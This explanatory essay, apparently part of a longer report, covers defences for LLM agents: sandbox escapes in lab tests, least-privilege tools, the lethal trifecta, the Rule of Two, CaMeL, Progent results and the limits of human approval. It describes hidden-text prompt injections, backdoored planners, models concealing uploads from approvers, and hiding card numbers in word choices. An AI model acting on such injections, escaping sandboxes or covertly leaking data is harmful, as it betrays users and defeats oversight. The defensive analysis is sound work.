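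These tests involved hacking tasks and models with reduced safeguards, so they don't show how often an ordinary coding agent would do the same. Neither company attributes the incidents to a backdoor or to prompt injection by an outside attacker. The incidents show that even a well-known laboratory's sandbox can fail, and that a very capable model may find flaws the sandbox's designers missed.

Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants testers to check that configuration before every evaluation, keep the keys for the model's service outside the sandbox, and monitor the model in real time. By default, the environment should have no connection except to the model. When Anthropic reviewed its recent tests, it found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the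 sandbox.

A second check helps most if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose a configuration error leaves the network open in one run out of 100, and a separate check before each run catches nine out of ten such errors. Only one run in 1,000 would start with an open network. But a check that only reads the same faulty settings file may catch none of the errors. A better test is to try a harmless connection from inside the sandbox to an unapproved address and see whether it fails. Anthropic's documentation suggests similar trials for Claude Code, and the company could run them after each update.

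Monitoring also requires someone to act on what it finds. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has since begun building more isolated sandboxes and further restricting internet access. The outside organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour.

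Anthropic acknowledges that its tests before release hadn't revealed misbehaviour this severe. This gives the company using Heron another reason not to rely on X's test results alone, but it can test its own sandbox without knowing how X trained Heron.

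## What least-privilege tool access can and cannot prevent

A sandbox that permits outgoing mail can't stop an injected prompt from making an email agent send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. The company running the agent therefore also has to limit what the agent can do with its tools.

### Narrowing the email agent's permissions

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed least privilege in 1975 among their principles for protecting information in computers, along with complete mediation, which means checking every access. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, apply both principles to tool calls. Software outside the model should check every call and allow only what the task needs.

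In practice, agents often get much more. Jiang and colleagues observe that organisations frequently give them broad permissions and long-lived credentials to make sure they can finish their tasks. The email agent can read the whole mailbox, search all the internal files and email anyone. But to answer one customer about a late delivery, it needs only one email, one order record and one reply. The company could narrow its permissions in four ways:

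- **Fewer tools.** The agent can answer customers without being able to delete messages, add attachments or set up automatic forwarding.
- **Narrower arguments.** An argument is a detail that the model fills in when it calls a tool. With a "send email" tool, Heron supplies the recipient and the text. With a "reply" tool, it supplies only the text, and the harness adds the address. The company could also replace the general file search with a tool that looks up the orders of the customer who wrote.
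- **Short-lived credentials.** If the agent's login expires after ten minutes, an attacker who steals it has little time to use it.
- **Permissions for each task.** The harness can grant access to the order record when the employee makes the request and withdraw it once the reply has gone out.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that some tool standards already let users grant access for one task or one occasion, but it considers permissions that follow an agent through a long task an open research problem. Temporary permissions are also inconvenient for recurring work, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, because someone has to keep renewing them.

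Suppose the company makes all four changes, and then a customer's email arrives with an instruction in white text to send last month's order list to an outside address. Heron may still try to obey, but it has no tool that opens the list, and it can't enter an address in the reply tool. The worst it can do is send the customer a strange reply.

The harness also needs a reliable source for the customer's address. Attackers can forge the sender's name on an email and direct replies to a different address. If the harness uses that reply address, an attacker posing as a customer could receive that customer's order details. It would be safer to use the address in the customer's record and leave emails from unknown addresses to an employee.

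### The confused deputy

The white text works on the original agent because the agent has permissions that the email's author lacks. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. In the classic example, a compiler has permission to update a company's billing records. A user without that permission names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites the records.

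Ordinary permission checks don't catch this. The email agent is allowed to open the order list and to send email, so each tool call passes. A check would also have to consider whom the agent is acting for. When the agent answers a customer, it could have access only to what that customer is entitled to see. The narrower lookup tool limits access in this way.

A backdoored agent can misuse its tools without being tricked, so it isn't confused in this sense. The lookup tool still restricts it in the same way, because the tool returns one customer's orders whatever the reason for the call.

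### Four sets of permissions

The table compares four ways of limiting what the agent can send. In each case, the agent can still read the whole mailbox and all the internal files.

| Permissions | Worst result under an injection | Worst result under a backdoor | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Tells the employee something false, such as new bank details for a supplier | The same, even if every email is harmless | The employee writes and sends every reply |
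| Read and draft | Puts false or private information in a draft, which the employee sends | The same, possibly in drafts to many customers | The employee checks and sends every reply |
| Reply to the sender only | Sends internal files to an attacker who wrote the email | Sends internal files to anyone whose email contains the trigger | The agent can't contact a courier or start a conversation |
| Send to anyone | Sends internal files to any address and fraudulent emails to every contact | The same, perhaps at every company using the model on the same date | None |

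An agent that can reply only to the sender can still leak data, because the sender may be the attacker. An attacker could email a question about a parcel with hidden instructions to include the company's price list, and an agent that followed them would send the list back to the attacker. To make this permission safe, the company also has to limit what the agent can read.

A model with read-only access can still leak data if the employee's screen displays links or images from its answer. The model can put private information into a web address, and clicking the link or loading the image then sends that information to whoever runs the site. The harness can prevent this by showing the answer as plain text.

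Letting the agent email the company's own staff freely is also risky. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns against treating internal recipients as safe. A hijacked agent could ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert, and the request would seem to come from someone they know.

The injection and backdoor columns are similar because the permissions limit both attacks equally. Accepting email only from known customers, however, would reduce the risk of an injection but wouldn't stop a backdoor that activates on a set date.

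### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

One well-known rule limits which permissions an agent can combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that lead the agent to fetch the private data and send it out.

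The email agent has all three. A single tool server for GitHub, the code-sharing site, also had them. Willison describes an exploit in which the server could read public bug reports, open private code and publish proposed changes containing that code. Someone who installs tools from different suppliers can also end up with all three without noticing, and no single supplier can prevent it.

Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft, but not every harm. If the company cut off the email agent's access to private data, a hijacked agent could still tell customers to pay their invoices into the attacker's account. If it cut off outside communication but let the agent edit internal records, an injection could make the agent change a supplier's bank details. Willison's rule is about data theft, so it doesn't cover either case.

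Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent should have at most two of them within a session, which lasts until the harness clears the prompt. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta's own example is an email assistant:

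- It can process email only from trusted senders, with access to the inbox and permission to send.
- It can process email from anyone and send messages, but without any private data.
- It can process email from anyone and read the inbox, but send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

Meta's Rule of Two would forbid the unsupervised agent that edits bank details, because changing a record counts as the third property. But it still permits the agent that sends false payment instructions, because that agent has no private data. In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), Willison pointed out that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can do harm without any private data. He added that an exception for this combination would make the rule less simple.

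Meta's rule also fails to protect against backdoors. It lets an assistant read the inbox and send messages without supervision if the assistant processes email only from trusted senders. A model with a date-triggered backdoor could then send the whole inbox to a stranger, even though every email in it came from a trusted sender.

A commenter called kloud suggested in the same discussion that model weights could count as untrusted. On that view, every agent whose model might have a backdoor already has the first property. Without supervision, it could access private data or take actions, but not both. The rule would be much safer, but it would prohibit nearly every useful unsupervised email agent.

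### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

A company that wants all three properties could try to keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this with two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. For the email agent, it might go like this:

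1. An employee types, "Answer this morning's email about the late delivery with the tracking details." One model, the planner, sees this request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the order number, looks up the order, composes a reply and sends it to the customer.
2. The interpreter runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. To find the order number, the interpreter gives the email to another model, the quarantined model, which has no tools. This model has to answer in a fixed format, such as an order number, and the planner never sees the answer.
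4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their tags, so anything that depends on the customer's email stays marked as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy. For example, it may send a reply only if the recipient is allowed to read everything in it. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the employee.

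The white text can still fool the quarantined model. But the program has no step that opens last month's order list, and the text can't add one. The attacker could make the quarantined model return another customer's order number, but the interpreter would look up that order, check who may read it, and block the reply because only the other customer may.

The tags are CaMeL's main addition to a design that Willison proposed in 2023. His design also separated the planner from the untrusted text, but it didn't check the values that the quarantined model returned. An attacker could therefore make that model return the attacker's address instead of the customer's, and the agent would send the document to the attacker.

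### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states CaMeL's protection as a theorem and proves it for a small programming language that can express CaMeL's design. The theorem is that changing data labelled untrusted cannot affect any value the system treats as trusted, however many times an attacker rewrites the email. A classifier gives no such guarantee, because each new wording is another chance to get past it.

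The guarantee covers only what the labels and policies cover. The employee's request counts as trusted, so an injection in text the employee pastes into it can reach the planner. A false statement in the reply can also get through, because CaMeL's developers didn't set out to prevent misleading text. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the developers also demonstrated two side channels, which reveal private information without sending it directly. In one, an attacker made the program stop with an error under certain conditions, so whether it stopped revealed something about the data.

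With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output. None of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed.

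Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) compared defences on a benchmark with 349 environments but left out CaMeL, because a generic adapter couldn't reproduce its interpreter and policies faithfully. A company with one email agent has a much smaller job, but would have to repeat it whenever it added a tool.

CaMeL is least suited to tasks in which the content of an email determines the action. If an employee says, "Do whatever the customer asks," the planner has too little information to make a plan. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action, but an attacker can then try to deceive the user instead.

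*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) adds a check before the program runs. It turns the planner's program into a map that covers every path the program could take, then tests the map against the company's rules. A rule might require the agent to look up the customer's record before it replies. If a path breaks a rule, the software describes that path to the planner, which can write a better program. The company avoids paying for a long task that CaMeL would have blocked at the last step. The map can include paths that the program would never take, so the check sometimes rejects a safe program.

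### Simpler patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that follow one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The table shows all six applied to the email agent. CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

| Pattern | How the email agent would work | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if only the employee's request goes to the model |
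| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any email | Change the search terms or the text of the reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only a yes or no, for example | Get itself into the wrong category |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and a quarantined one reads, as in Willison's 2023 design | Change the text or address that the quarantined model returns |
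| Code then execute | The model writes its plan as a program | Change the values that the program handles, within whatever checks it has |
| Context minimisation | The model turns a request into a database query, and the harness removes the request before the model writes the answer | Cause the wrong query |

The safest design patterns also restrict an agent the most. An action selector could send a standard apology for a late delivery, but it couldn't answer a customer who asks whether a neighbour may sign for the parcel. Planning in advance restricts an email assistant less, because the order of its actions rarely depends on what an email contains. But a hostile email could still make the assistant search for more sensitive information and hide it in a reply it had already planned to send.

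Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't expect a general-purpose agent to offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, so they recommend building agents for particular tasks. The company would probably be better off with separate agents for answering delivery questions and sorting invoices than with a single agent that does both.

### Testing a permission layer against an adapting attacker

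CaMeL requires the company to rebuild its agent, whereas Progent can be added to an existing one. In Progent, a language model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted tool calls and arguments, which ordinary software enforces. By default, the model can also widen the list during the task, so an attacker might try to influence the model.

Narisetty and colleagues tested this in June 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's permissions. Their adaptive attack tried to get the model to permit a harmful action by describing it as a routine, already authorised step. The table gives averages over three runs.

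| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success in banking tasks | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success in workplace chat tasks | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success in email and calendar tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average share of user tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

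Progent clearly helped, which fits Ma and colleagues' results for defences that restrict an agent's actions. But the adaptive attack may have been weak, because the polite wording meant to fool the permission writer probably also made the agent less likely to obey. The email and calendar tasks don't test Progent, because the attack failed there even without a defence. With Progent, the agent also completed two-fifths fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

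The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same approach, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. They acknowledge that an attack using only permitted actions might still succeed, and they haven't tried one. For example, the email agent could send the price list to a customer who asked about a parcel.

### What if the planner has a backdoor?

All these tests use an honest model. Narisetty and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't control the weights, and both Ma and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues make similar assumptions. These assumptions are reasonable in research on prompt injection, but the company can't be sure they hold for Heron.

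Suppose the company uses Heron as CaMeL's planner. The planner never sees customers' emails, so an email about marigolds can't trigger its backdoor. But it does see the employee's request and perhaps the date. If either contains the trigger, Heron could write a program that answers the customer and then sends the customer list to a stranger.

CaMeL's separation of planning from reading doesn't help against a backdoored planner, because no untrusted text has influenced the plan. The tags that record where each value came from might not help either. CaMeLoT treats any value written directly into the program as trusted, which makes sense if a planner without a backdoor took the value from the employee's request. But a backdoored planner could write in the attacker's address, and the address would pass a rule that only checks whether it came from a trusted source.

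Whether the email goes out then depends on the company's other rules. The next table compares several limits. None of these studies tested a backdoored planner, so that column is inferred from how the systems work.

| Limit | Injection in a customer's email | Backdoored planner |
|---|---|---|
| Email text can't add steps to the plan | Holds | Doesn't help, because the planner writes the steps |
| The recipient's address can't come from untrusted text | Holds | Fails if the planner writes the address itself |
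| A model writes the permissions for each task | Usually holds | Fails if the backdoored model writes them |
| The recipient must be on a list the company keeps | Holds | Holds |
| The login opens only this customer's record | Holds | Holds |
| The harness sends one email per request | Holds | Holds |

Limits on an agent's tool access hold only if people set them in advance, ordinary software enforces them, and the model can't change them. Such limits don't depend on the model's account of what the task requires. If a company restricts the agent to a list of names, for example, the agent's login must not be able to add to that list.

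The company could also use models from different publishers for planning and reading. Willison notes that the quarantined model can be a small one on the user's own machine, while a hosted model plans without receiving the contents of the emails. This protects the company's data from an honest but curious publisher. It doesn't stop a backdoored planner from writing a program that sends the data elsewhere, though a rule limiting who can receive the data might.

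If the quarantined model has the backdoor instead, a marigold email can still trigger it, although the model can't call tools. It could then put false information in a reply, misreport an order number, or leave out a penalty clause when the company asks it to summarise a contract. Limits on recipients or logins can't prevent these errors.

A backdoored model could hide private data in ordinary wording. Suppose each reply has ten places where either of two phrases would sound natural, such as "Kind regards" and "Best wishes". Each choice can carry one bit, so a reply can carry ten. A 16-digit card number takes 54 bits, or six replies. An attacker who wrote in as a customer six times could collect the number from messages that look normal to everyone else. The company's best protection is to keep the model from reading card numbers.

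### What human approval catches

In most of these designs, a person decides when the rules can't. A careful employee would notice an email to a strange address, an unrequested attachment or a promise of a refund the company doesn't offer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a sufficiently vigilant user could stop many attacks on an email assistant. Approval can catch a backdoor as well as an injection, because the employee checks the action and doesn't need to know its cause.

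Some attacks get past even a careful employee. A draft can contain invisible characters that carry data. A wrong delivery date looks just like a right one unless the employee opens the order record. With a coding agent, the employee may have to judge a command that only a specialist would understand.

The employee also needs to see the real action, not just the model's description of it. SilentCall's backdoored models never mentioned their uploads, so an employee who approved their summaries would have approved the theft too. The harness should show the actual recipient, text and attachments, and remove any invisible characters. These steps wouldn't reveal a code hidden in ordinary wording, such as the choice between "Kind regards" and "Best wishes".

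Fatigue can also weaken human approval. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through requests may create only an "illusion of oversight", and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while tired and jet-lagged. These warnings are plausible, but none includes data on how often people approve harmful actions by an agent.

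The closest thing to a measurement is a test in which Progent's developers attacked their own system while a simulated user automatically approved requests. Narisetty and colleagues report that about 0.5% to 4.2% of the attacks succeeded. This suggests that fixed limits can still stop most attacks when the approver isn't paying attention, but it doesn't show how often real employees stop paying attention.

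Companies have reasons to make their agents ask for approval less often. According to Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans in 2026. Fewer requests would also save time for whoever reviews the email agent's drafts. If checking each draft against the order record takes two minutes, checking 100 a day takes more than three hours, and an employee with other work will start to skim.

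The company could instead let the harness send routine delivery replies to addresses in its records, using only the recipient's data. It could require the employee's approval only for replies that mention a payment, go to a new address or include an attachment. If that leaves three drafts a day, the employee needs about six minutes to check them properly.
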